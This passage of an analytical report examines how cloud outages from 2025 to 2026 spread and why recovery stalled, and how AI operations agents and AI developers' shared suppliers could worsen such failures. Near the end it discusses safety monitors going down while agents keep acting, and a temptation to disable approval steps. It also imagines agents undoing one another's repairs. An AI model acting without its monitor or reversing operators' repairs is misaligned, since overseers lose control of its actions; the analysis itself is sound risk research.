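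Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. They compared the abstract model with more realistic simulations of a power grid and its communications network. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the two made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the communications network to contain a failure. Similarly, a cloud control plane can spread a bad change, but it also lets customers move away from a failing zone.

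The June 2025 outage also fits the model poorly. Google's failure brought down some of Cloudflare's services, but neither company reported that Cloudflare's problems then worsened Google's. The model is a good reason to look for mutual dependence between providers, but it can't predict how much damage the cloud could withstand.

### What failed together in six outages

Besides the AWS outage of October 2025 and Microsoft's in November 2026, six large outages since mid-2025 have published causes.

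| Outage | Cause | What was shared | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy update | Policy data copied to every region | Worldwide | Up to 2 hours in most regions; about 2 h 40 min in Iowa |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | Incompatible configuration data | Configuration sent to servers worldwide | Worldwide, including Microsoft 365 and Xbox | Over 8 hours |
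| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A file that doubled in size | A file sent to every machine | Worldwide, including X | About 3 hours for most traffic; nearly 6 in all |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A cleanup program that misread an empty value | The system that manages customers' internet addresses | About a quarter of the address blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare | 6 hours |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Location | Data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | No total published; disrupted again weeks later |
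| Google's London region, October 2026 | A cable fault, then generators that did not start | Control logic and voltage sensors | One zone, with effects across the region | 6 h 8 min |

None of the published explanations mentions an AI agent, though ordinary automation did contribute. Google's preliminary report on the June 2025 outage, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, attributed the outage to an "invalid automated quota update". A company might leave an agent's role out of its report, as the dispute over Kiro suggests, but the stated causes are enough to explain these outages.

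### Small changes that went everywhere

Four of the six outages began with a small change to data or settings. Google's outage is the best documented, in an incident report that Ventrata reposted for its customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google checks every request to its cloud with a program called Service Control, which confirms that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check and released it one region at a time. Nothing went wrong, because no policy used the new code yet. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read the blank fields.

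As in the CrowdStrike failure, having separate regions did not help during an outage of Google's cloud. Quotas have to be the same worldwide, so every region used the same data. Palo Alto Networks' *App-ID Cloud Engine (ACE)* (2025) records that one of the security company's services failed in all its regions during the outage. GitLab's *Incident Review* likewise concluded that using several zones gives little protection against a global fault at the provider.

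Google's public status page also ran on the failed systems, so the company took about an hour to post its first notice. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud too, and lost it along with the systems it tracked. An operations agent that relied on that monitoring would have had no data during the outage.

Cloudflare's November outage began when a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots. According to the company's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the file doubled in size and went out to every machine in the network. The software that read it failed because the file now exceeded its size limit. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) gives the start time as 11:20 UTC. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30 and everything by 17:06, according to Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident*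 (2025).

In February 2026, a Cloudflare program meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers stopped it (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). The error resembles the faulty query that once selected every content-delivery machine at Google.

The Azure Front Door outage is the most relevant to customers' agents. Front Door is a network of Microsoft servers that receives visitors' requests and passes them to customers' systems. Microsoft's review found that customers had made a valid sequence of configuration changes. Two versions of Microsoft's control-plane software processed those changes and produced incompatible data, which exposed a hidden bug in the servers. Microsoft released the data in stages, but each server did not crash until some minutes after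 accepting it, by which time the health checks had passed.

A customer's agent can normally damage only what the customer rents, but in this outage, correct changes that customers were permitted to make helped disable a service used worldwide. Similarly, in June 2021, one customer's valid change at Fastly, a content-delivery company, triggered a bug that made 85% of the network return errors. If agents make ten times as many changes as people did, they will probably trigger such bugs sooner, even if every change is correct.

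The provider's own agents could do this kind of damage more directly. An operations agent might edit policy data, routing rules or security files during an incident. If it can edit only one customer's server, a mistake would probably do limited damage, but a bad edit to a file copied to every region could cause problems worldwide, even at a provider with a small market share.

### Backups that shared a cause

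The other two outages began with physical damage. The distance between AWS's zones guards against a flood or fire, but a war covers a larger area. The strikes in March 2026 damaged data centres in both the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where AWS has separate regions. A customer that kept its main systems in one region and its backup in the other could have lost both. This is an example of Rinaldi and colleagues' geographic link, but across an area too large for the usual layout of zones to protect against.

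Google's London data centre had two main connections to the electricity grid, a third on standby, batteries for about five minutes, and diesel generators with two controllers to start them. These protections failed on 20 October (Google Cloud, 2026). Engineers had disconnected one main connection for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off the other. The controllers should then have started the generators, but they treated the disconnected line as a working supply because its sensors were on the grid's side of the open switch, where there was still voltage.

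Both controllers ran identical logic and used the same sensors, so the backup repeated the first one's mistake. In beta-factor terms, the second controller protected the building only from a broken controller, not from a wrong rule. Two copies of one AI model checking each other's repairs would have much the same weakness. Backups had already failed together in London in July 2022, when several redundant cooling systems broke down at once in another of the region's zones, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022).

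The 2026 power failure affected only one zone, but customers in the other two also had trouble. Redirected work used up spare capacity there, and some regional services still needed components in the zone that had lost power. Apigee, a Google product that manages traffic between programs, should have survived because it is meant to keep three copies of its data in three separate zones. However, a scheduling mistake had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, and some customers got errors from Apigee for more than seven hours. Such a mistake is invisible until the zone fails, and neither market share figures nor a customer's own design documents would reveal it.

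Google found no impact outside its London region, but the outage also affected its customers' users in other countries. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reports problems with Revolut's card payments and the property website Rightmove. *Grossausfall bei Google Cloud* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that bank customers in Switzerland were affected, and *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Revolut listed 27 partly unavailable services in Singapore. A provider's accurate count of affected regions can therefore leave out much of the harm.

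A local fault can also reach other regions through the provider's own tools. In April 2023, a water leak at a Google data centre in Paris made some pages of the company's control panel unavailable worldwide (Google Cloud, 2023). Those pages gathered information from every region, and parts of them malfunctioned when the Paris region did not respond.

AI models can also share hidden components. On 27 February 2026, a faulty change to a safety filter caused errors for nearly two hours across all the Gemini models that Google rents to cloud customers, because they all used the same filter. An agent that switched from one Gemini model to another as a backup would not have avoided the problem.

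### Fewer outages, but larger ones

Concentration may still make most companies more reliable. Few could afford power supplies like those at Google's London data centre, even though those supplies failed in October. During the June 2025 outage, Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and had found its cause within ten, which a small company's staff would struggle to match. A customer that was down for the whole London outage, and at no other time that year, would still have had 99.93% availability.

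It is hard to show that cloud providers are more reliable than the systems they replaced, because companies seldom publish their own server failures, while every large cloud outage makes the news. But suppose a thousand companies run their own servers, and each is down for 20 hours a year at times unrelated to the others. If they all move to a more reliable provider, each might be down for only 5 hours a year, but they would all be down at the same time.

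The thousand companies' total downtime falls from 20,000 hours a year to 5,000. Before the move, about two companies were down at any moment, and almost never as many as twenty. After the move, usually none are down, but for five hours a year all thousand are down at once.

Whether the move reduces harm depends on how harm grows with the number of companies that are down at once. If harm grows in proportion to that number, the move cuts the average harm by three-quarters. If it grows with the square of the number, so that ten companies failing together do a hundred times as much harm as one, the move multiplies the average harm by about 76.

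Harm could grow faster than the number of companies affected because companies often substitute for each other. If one bank's cards stop working, a shopper can use a card from another bank, but not if both banks depend on the data centre that failed. Deccan Chronicle's *Power Outage Hits Google Cloud Services, Disrupting UK Banks* (2026) shows that this concern is realistic. Sharing a provider can also limit the harm, since one repair can restore service for everyone, whereas separate faults must each be diagnosed. The square is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true relationship.

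A provider can offset much of the effect of concentration by running separate regions. If it divides the thousand companies equally among ten regions that fail independently, the same calculation gives an increase of about 8 times instead of 76. Separate regions don't help against a fault that spreads through data all ten share, so keeping regions separate can matter more than having many providers.

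AI agents could change outage risk in the same way the move to the cloud did. If they repair routine faults faster, every company's average downtime will fall, but a flaw the agents share could still cause a rare failure in many regions at once.

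## How a local fault spreads and why recovery stalls

A flaw that reaches many regions does limited harm if engineers can undo it in minutes. The fifth premise is that they often can't, because faults spread between systems and recovery is slow. Load commonly causes both problems. When a server fails, its work moves to other servers, and users who were waiting send their requests again.

### How losing 14% of the servers can stop all of them

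Suppose a service has 100 identical servers, each running at 70% of its capacity and failing above 80%. If 14 of them stop, the other 86 take on their work, so each runs at 70 / 0.86 ≈ 81% and all 86 fail. If only 12 had stopped, the rest would have run at just under 80% and the service would have stayed up.

In general, if each server runs at load L and fails above C, the group can lose a share of its servers equal to

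1 − L/C

which is 12.5% here. At a load of 50%, it would be 37.5%. A company that saves money by running its servers fuller therefore gives up much of its protection, and it may not notice until several servers stop together.

Having some stronger servers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of the servers can run at up to 90%. When 14 stop, seven of each kind, the load on the rest passes 80% and the remaining 43 weaker servers fail. The 43 stronger ones would then have to run at 163% of capacity, so they fail too.

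The service could have survived by rejecting about 2% of requests. The 86 identical servers could have handled the rest without exceeding their limit of 80%. But a load balancer that passes on every request will overload all of them.

### Why a repaired service can stay down

When a request fails, the program that sent it usually sends it again. This works well for an occasional lost message, but during an overload the repeated requests add to the load. Engineers call this a retry storm.

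Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 70. The users' programs wait a few seconds for a response and send each request up to three times. A fault then halves the service's capacity for several minutes. A queue builds up until the programs time out and resend every request before the service responds to it. The service now receives 3 × 70 = 210 requests a second and answers none of them in time.

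When someone repairs the fault, capacity returns to 100 requests a second, but the service still receives 210. Its answers still arrive too late, so the repeated requests continue. The computer scientists Bronson, Huang and colleagues call this a metastable failure, in which a system stays down after the original cause has gone.

To end the overload, engineers would have to cut new requests from 70 a second to about 33, so that even with three attempts each they fit within the capacity of 100. They would have to turn away more than half of the users until the queue clears, even though the original fault is gone. The overload is worse when a request passes through several programs that each retry. If three programs make three attempts each, one click can produce 27 requests at the end of the chain.

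### The AWS outage of October 2025

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 (US Pacific time) began with a fault in DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region and continued for almost twelve hours after engineers had repaired that fault. DynamoDB is a database service that supports many customers and many of AWS's other services.

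Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory. AWS constantly adds and removes machines, so it uses automatic processes to keep the directory up to date. A Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, one in each of three zones, apply those plans independently, so that updates continue if a zone fails. Shortly before midnight, two of the Enactors collided:

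1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor quickly applied the newest of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor then started a cleanup, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had made its check too long ago for the check to stop this.
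5. The cleanup deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and so removed every machine from that address.

With the record empty, programs could no longer open new connections to the database through that address. The deletion also left all the Enactors unable to make further updates, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

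By then EC2, the service that rents out servers, had been losing the leases it needs to start new servers on its physical machines. Its management software keeps each lease by checking the machine every few minutes, and those checks depend on DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually expired.

When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and the software put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It closely resembles the retry example, except that the repeats came from AWS's own software rather than users.

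AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming requests at 4:14 am and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. Every machine had a lease again by 5:28 am.

That exposed hours of delayed changes in the system that distributes the network settings each new server needs. For much of the morning, customers could start servers, but the servers had no working network connection. AWS's load balancers began using some of them before their connections worked. Health checks on these servers alternated between failing and passing, so the load balancers kept removing working servers and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks and triggered automatic failover between zones, which took more healthy capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off automatic failover.

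Servers that were already running before the outage kept running, as AWS designed them to. But several other services failed because they needed to start new servers. Redshift, a database for analysing data, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. With no replacements available, some Redshift clusters got stuck partway through the repair and could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 am on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the official end of the outage.

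Customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but it relied on an account system that was returning incorrect responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but not if the responses were incorrect.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026, the longest of that month's cluster, resembles the load example, and its numbers are similar too. Connections to Exchange Online pass through gateway servers. In July, Microsoft began installing a Windows fix for those servers in stages over several weeks. The fix had a defect that caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource. Under certain loads, the waiting used up a server's processor and memory.

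As Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains, contention is worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then three conditions coincided:

- About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, moved automatically from one gateway system to the one that carries Exchange Online.
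- Nearly 14% of that gateway's server capacity was out of service. Microsoft's preliminary report blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day, while its final report of 20 November blamed planned maintenance.
- North American traffic reached its peak.

According to Microsoft, the gateway could normally have handled all three together, but with the defect, servers began to lock up. The preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), describes how traffic then moved from each failed server to those still running, which had the same defect and now had more work. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Even without retries, the remaining fifth would have faced about five times their usual share of the load.

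Barriers between groups of servers in different regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem kept them from working. Exchange Online could not switch to the other gateway system either. Microsoft said this is impossible "for scale reasons" (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

Engineers took three hours to establish that the servers were overloaded because so many others were unavailable, not because traffic had risen. Restarting servers helped little, since waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned. This looks like a metastable failure, except that the original cause, a defect on every server, was still present. The engineers therefore had to remove the defect as well as control the load.

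### Why ordinary rollback did not work

Engineers often respond to an outage by undoing the latest change. Microsoft's tools for this include rollback to an earlier version and feature flags (switches that turn off new code remotely). Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president whom Constantin quotes, said these tools could not quickly reverse the faulty change because it was several months old. Undoing the week's changes would have left the defect in place, and restoring the whole system to its July version could have removed every fix installed since.

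The engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier state. They began installing it at 7:20 am UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, and brought servers back in batches, starting with the Asia-Pacific region. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption ended at 4:10 pm UTC, nearly nine hours after installation began. Microsoft said it had deliberately restored service in stages, checking at each one that the system was stable.

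Once the directory was working again, AWS had nothing to roll back. The remaining problem was a queue of unfinished work, which an older version of the software would also have had to process.

Microsoft denied on 13 November that AI was the cause, before it had finished investigating. Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* quotes the statement, in which Microsoft also attributed the problem to a network capacity upgrade. Later reports replaced that explanation with the July fix. Still, the cause Microsoft settled on is an ordinary software defect, and ordinary automation moved the traffic.

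### Agents that all move to the same place

AWS and Microsoft attribute these outages to conventional software, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The main worry is that a genuine alarm could send many agents to the same zone at once, just as a false status page could.

Suppose a region has three zones of equal size. Zone A is 60% full, B is 55% full and C is 65% full. When A fails, B and C together have enough room for its work. Each customer's agent checks the load figures and moves its work to B, which has more room than C. B now has 115% of the work it can handle and fails. All the work then moves to C, which is left with 180%. If the agents had moved one after another, using up-to-date figures, they would have filled both zones to 90%.

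All the agents act before the figures reflect what the others have done. Engineers would probably choose B too, but some would take five minutes and others an hour, so the later ones would see B filling up.

The speed at which requests arrive also matters for the control plane. Suppose a thousand companies each need 60 new servers, and the control plane can start 100 a second, enough to finish in ten minutes. If engineers send the requests over an hour, it receives about 17 a second, well within its capacity. If agents send them all within one minute, it receives 1,000 a second, and any requests that time out come back as retries.

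If B slows down instead of failing, the agents might move again. Suppose they move all the work that came from A to C, because C is only 65% full. C rises to 125%, B drops back to 55%, and the agents have a reason to return to B. Chance could break the cycle. If each agent had only a 40% probability of moving, B would settle at roughly 91% and C at roughly 89%. But copies of one model behave too much alike for companies to count on chance to spread their agents out.

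Conventional scripts can also synchronise this way, and a simple script on a fixed timer may do so more exactly than an agent would. Agents would add the most risk where they replace people who now make these decisions at different speeds.

### Agents that undo each other's repairs

In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, imagines three agents responding to a slow database. One doubles the database's capacity. A second, whose job is to control costs, treats the extra capacity as waste and starts to remove it. A third sends more traffic to the database. Two minutes later the database is down, although each agent did what its owner had asked.

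Vaccaro argues that an agent can't reliably tell whether another agent's action was a mistake or a decision. The AWS outage offers a plausible example. Suppose AWS had assigned an agent to keep its load balancers correctly configured. At 9:36 am that agent would have found automatic failover switched off, which is normally an error. Switching it back on would have undone the repair that was bringing healthy machines back into service.

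The article is an opinion piece, and its scenario is invented. Vaccaro supports it with real outages, including one at AWS in which two systems were supposedly "each working correctly". AWS itself calls the collision a latent defect. Each Enactor followed its program, but the program relied on an out-of-date check, and a second check at the moment of writing could have prevented the overwrite. The outage is good evidence that automated processes can interact badly, but weaker evidence that they can do so without a flaw in any of them, or that AI agents would do it more often.

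Customers' agents could also interfere with the provider's repairs. In October 2025, AWS limited requests to help EC2 recover. Customers who asked for new servers got either an "insufficient capacity" or a "request limit exceeded" error. The first was misleading, because the machines existed but lacked the internal leases EC2 needed to put new servers on them. An agent that took the error literally might request another type of server or try another zone, adding to the load engineers were trying to reduce. This might help the agent's owner if few others did it, but could delay recovery for everyone if thousands did.

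AWS could switch off its own failover when it became harmful, but it can't switch off its customers' agents. It can refuse their requests. Refusing them protects the control plane only if rejecting a request takes much less work than carrying it out and the agents respond by waiting.

*SREGym* and Incident-Arena can't show how likely these conflicts are, because they measure how well an agent repairs a system, not how agents with different owners affect one another. Ross and colleagues simulated markets with many agents, but the size of the effects there doesn't carry over to cloud operations, because a trader's order changes a price, while an operations agent's request uses up capacity. A closer experiment would give many agents separate systems that depend on one control plane with limited capacity, then compare how long outages last when agents, scripts or people respond.

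### Could agents shorten an outage?

Agents might also diagnose faults faster than engineers do. How much time that would save depends on where the time goes.

| Outage | Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Finding the cause | 50 min |
| | Restoring the database's addresses | 1 h 47 min |
| | Renewing the leases | 3 h 3 min |
| | Clearing the network backlog | 5 h 8 min |
| | Lifting the limits on requests | 3 h 14 min |
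| Microsoft, November 2026 | Establishing why the servers had too much work | 3 h |
| | Finding a remedy and starting to install it | 12 h |
| | Restoring service | 8 h 50 min |

An agent that had instantly found the cause of AWS's roughly 14-hour outage would have directly saved 50 minutes. It might have saved far more indirectly, because the leases ran out gradually while DynamoDB was unreachable, and an earlier repair would have left fewer to renew. If few enough remained, the management software might have renewed them all before they timed out and avoided the collapse.

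At Microsoft, AI could have saved the most time during the 12 hours before the remedy was ready, since AI models are good at searching code and writing fixes. But a mistake in an emergency fix could have affected every gateway server in the world, so Microsoft would still have had to test it. AI would have saved less time in the last nine hours, because bringing the servers back too quickly could have overwhelmed them again.

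The best opportunity to intervene may have come before the outage. A few gateway servers failed in some regions after the Teams traffic arrived, hours before the American peak. An agent that connected those failures with the traffic shift could have suggested moving Teams back, if the other gateway could handle it, even without knowing about the July defect. But connecting scattered alarms is difficult for current agents, as their low scores in *SRE-Marathon* suggest.

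## AI developers as customers of the same infrastructure

An AI model can help engineers repair an outage only if the model itself is running. The sixth premise, that AI developers depend on the cloud, is fairly easy to establish because several leading models run on rented machines. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) reports that the failure of AWS's Northern Virginia region in October 2025 disrupted ChatGPT. It is harder to find out how much a developer depends on any one supplier, and whether losing that supplier would also hinder repairs.

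### Where the models run

Google runs its Gemini models on its own cloud. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok in its own data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. In late 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from AWS. More details of Anthropic's contracts are public because the company filed for a share sale in October 2026.

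| Anthropic's supplier | Commitment | Rival that uses the same supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | SpaceXAI |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | OpenAI |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | OpenAI |

Anthropic must pay the three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes these figures from an amended filing. Anthropic also has smaller suppliers such as Lambda and Nscale. No supplier in the table accounts for more than a third of the total, but Anthropic shares a supplier with each of its three rivals. A fault at AWS or Microsoft could therefore affect both Claude and ChatGPT, and a fault in Memphis could affect both Claude and Grok.

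The totals also cover very different periods. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the SpaceXAI contracts run only into 2029 and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, so its minimum averages about $0.9 billion a month.

Anthropic's recent spending suggests that it relies heavily on Memphis. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the company's $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to short-term capacity. Anthropic doesn't name the seller, but SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, received about $5.0 billion that quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If this is the same money, about half of Anthropic's computing spending that quarter went to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing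 would be lower, because short-term capacity costs significantly more.

The relationship began in May 2026, when Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the site's capacity as more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training the next version of Grok, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Claude and Grok may therefore share a data centre, even though Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and SpaceX reportedly had trouble connecting that site to its others (Bloomberg, cited in Ana Maria Constantin's 2026 *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

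### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within an hour and a half. Outages of each are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. The table gives times in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
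| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at the Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the main fault, 16:55 for the whole incident | A routing error |
| Gemini (unconfirmed) | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None, as Google listed no incident |

Many people suspected a cloud or network provider that all the developers used. Azure was an obvious candidate because it serves both OpenAI and Anthropic, but its public dashboard showed no broad outage, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* adds that AWS and Google Cloud also reported no downtime and that Cloudflare said its services were operating normally.

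SpaceXAI came closest to admitting a connection. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes the company's apology to "impacted compute partners", but SpaceXAI did not name them. Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not disclose what had failed. Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis.

The errors at Claude and Grok probably did share a cause. They began seven minutes apart, Anthropic was renting computing capacity in Memphis, and SpaceXAI acknowledged that the fault there had affected its tenants. Claude's errors started first, but times on status pages are too approximate for that to count against a shared cause.

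Claude's recovery is also consistent with it. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 13:41. Seven models were affected at first, but by 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems. All seven were working again 51 minutes before Grok was. Anthropic may have been moving its models out of Memphis one at a time, but its engineers could equally have been repairing an unrelated fault in its own systems.

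### Shared cause, moving users or coincidence

ChatGPT's failure is harder to explain, because no public evidence connects OpenAI to the Memphis site. It may have been a coincidence. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives ChatGPT's availability over 90 days as 99.64%, which amounts to about 7.8 hours of downtime. If each outage lasts two hours, there are 3.9 of them in 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The trouble at Claude and Grok lasted 3.7 hours in all. A two-hour outage would overlap with it by starting at any point in those 3.7 hours or in the two hours before, so the chance of an overlap is about

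3.9 × (3.7 + 2) / 2,160 ≈ 0.01

IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), which measures disruption by user complaints, reports that four AI apps had a total of 51 days of heavy disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. That is about 13 per app, and using this figure in place of 3.9 raises the chance of a coincidence to about 3%. If outages happened only in the busiest quarter of the week, either estimate would be four times as high. A coincidence is therefore unlikely but quite possible, especially as AI services have so many outages that could overlap.

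Another possibility is that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, as some users suggested at the time. Tauschek adds that automated retries and failover could have contributed. This would be a cascading failure between competitors. However, ChatGPT failed 73 minutes after Grok, and software that switches providers automatically would have done so within seconds or minutes. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, which doesn't obviously point to overload either, although someone might have changed the routing to cope with extra traffic.

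The complaints about Gemini may be the best evidence that people and programs switched to it from ChatGPT. They began about two minutes after ChatGPT's routing error and ended about two minutes before OpenAI fixed it. Switching could produce that pattern, but so could a fault in something both services used. The times for Gemini are also approximate, and Google never confirmed a problem.

Records that the companies already have could separate the three explanations:

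| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Shared cause | Errors start together in requests that use the same site, supplier or network route |
| Users moving | OpenAI's traffic rises after 13:23 and before its errors begin, mostly from people who also use Claude or Grok |
| Coincidence | OpenAI's traffic is normal, and its routing error has a separate trigger |

Claude and Grok could have failed from a shared cause, and ChatGPT at the same time by coincidence. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its traffic for that morning and what triggered the routing error. It gave a root cause for an earlier outage, on 2 June (OpenAI, 2026), but in its status notice for 3 September it said only that it had applied a mitigation and that the problem was resolved.

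The effect on customers was the same under all three explanations. A company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup had trouble with both for at least 34 minutes.

### When the repair tools need repairing

An AI developer's dependence on a cloud provider becomes more dangerous if the provider also depends on the developer's model. Suppose a provider's operations agent uses a model hosted in one of the provider's own regions, and the agent makes a bad change to that region's network that leaves the model unreachable. The agent can't undo the change because it can't work without the model, and the model will stay unreachable until someone repairs the network.

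Agents and the cloud are interdependent in Rinaldi and colleagues' strict sense, because agents operate the cloud and the cloud runs the models that the agents depend on. This interdependence may be closest at Google, which builds the model, the cloud and the agent that responds to the cloud's alerts. Microsoft also relies heavily on operations agents, and its cloud hosts models from OpenAI.

Many faults would not disable the agent needed to repair them. If the control plane alone fails, the servers that run the model keep working, so the agent can still investigate and recommend a repair. The worst faults are those that cut off otherwise healthy servers, such as network, DNS or login failures.

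Facebook had a failure of this kind in October 2021, without any AI agents. A maintenance command disconnected the network between its data centres. A program that checks such commands should have blocked it, but the program had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers then withdrew the routes that let the rest of the internet find them, so Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. As Tauschek notes, the failure also disabled the company's internal tools, which slowed the recovery. According to Facebook, engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where strict physical security delayed them further.

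In February 2017, an AWS engineer trying to remove a few servers from the storage service S3 mistyped a value and removed far too many. AWS could not easily update its public status page because the tool it used to do this relied on S3. Recovery took more than four hours, partly because AWS had not fully restarted the affected systems in years. An AI developer that lost a whole site could face both problems, since its repair agents might be down and its staff might never have restarted everything from scratch.

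Facebook's engineers could still repair the network by hand because they understood it and could get to the equipment. AI agents might make that harder over time. Suppose engineers without an agent take three hours to repair a typical outage. An agent cuts this to one hour, but after a few years the engineers are out of practice and need six hours when the agent is unavailable. If that happens in a tenth of outages, the average falls to

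0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 hours

so the company's record looks twice as good. But the outages that also stop the agent now last twice as long, and those tend to be the ones that hit many organisations together.

### How much developers rely on their own agents

According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing, Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models increasingly build their successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

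The 90% figure measures who writes the code, which doesn't establish who can repair the service. An engineer who has reviewed every change may understand the system well, and a short outage mainly delays new work. The danger is greater if engineers have stopped reading the code closely, as the anonymous Amazon engineer described, because they would then have to learn the system during the outage.

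The September outage affected Anthropic's models and its coding agent, Claude Code. Engineers at Anthropic may therefore have lost their usual tool for repairing software when they needed it. The public notices don't show whether the company kept a separate copy running for its staff, or whether any of its agents took part in the repair.

### Would safety monitoring fail too?

AI developers also use software, often another AI model, to monitor their agents. If the monitor runs on the same infrastructure as the agents, one outage can stop both. This is fairly safe, since a stopped agent can't do much harm. It is more dangerous when an agent keeps working after its monitor has stopped.

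Putting the monitor on a different supplier can make that case more common. If the agent and the monitor each run 99.5% of the time and fail independently, the agent works without a monitor for

0.995 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 44 hours a year

whereas if they always fail together, it never does. A separate supplier still has advantages, because engineers can use the monitor to study what happened after the agents have failed.

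The risk depends more on what the agent does when the monitor is unavailable than on whether the two share suppliers. If every action needs the monitor's approval, the agent has to wait. If the monitor only reads records of past actions, the agent carries on and nobody notices a harmful change until later. Waiting is safer, but it makes the monitor a single point of failure, like the safety filter that Google's Gemini models shared. During an outage, when a mistake would do the most damage, a company might be tempted to switch off the approval step so that its agents could help with the repairs.

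### Several suppliers and an off switch

Developers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they don't rely on a single cloud. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has spent years building software that distributes its work across suppliers and several kinds of chip. Anthropic is also arranging for partners to run data centres dedicated to its own use, which should reduce its dependence on the large providers.

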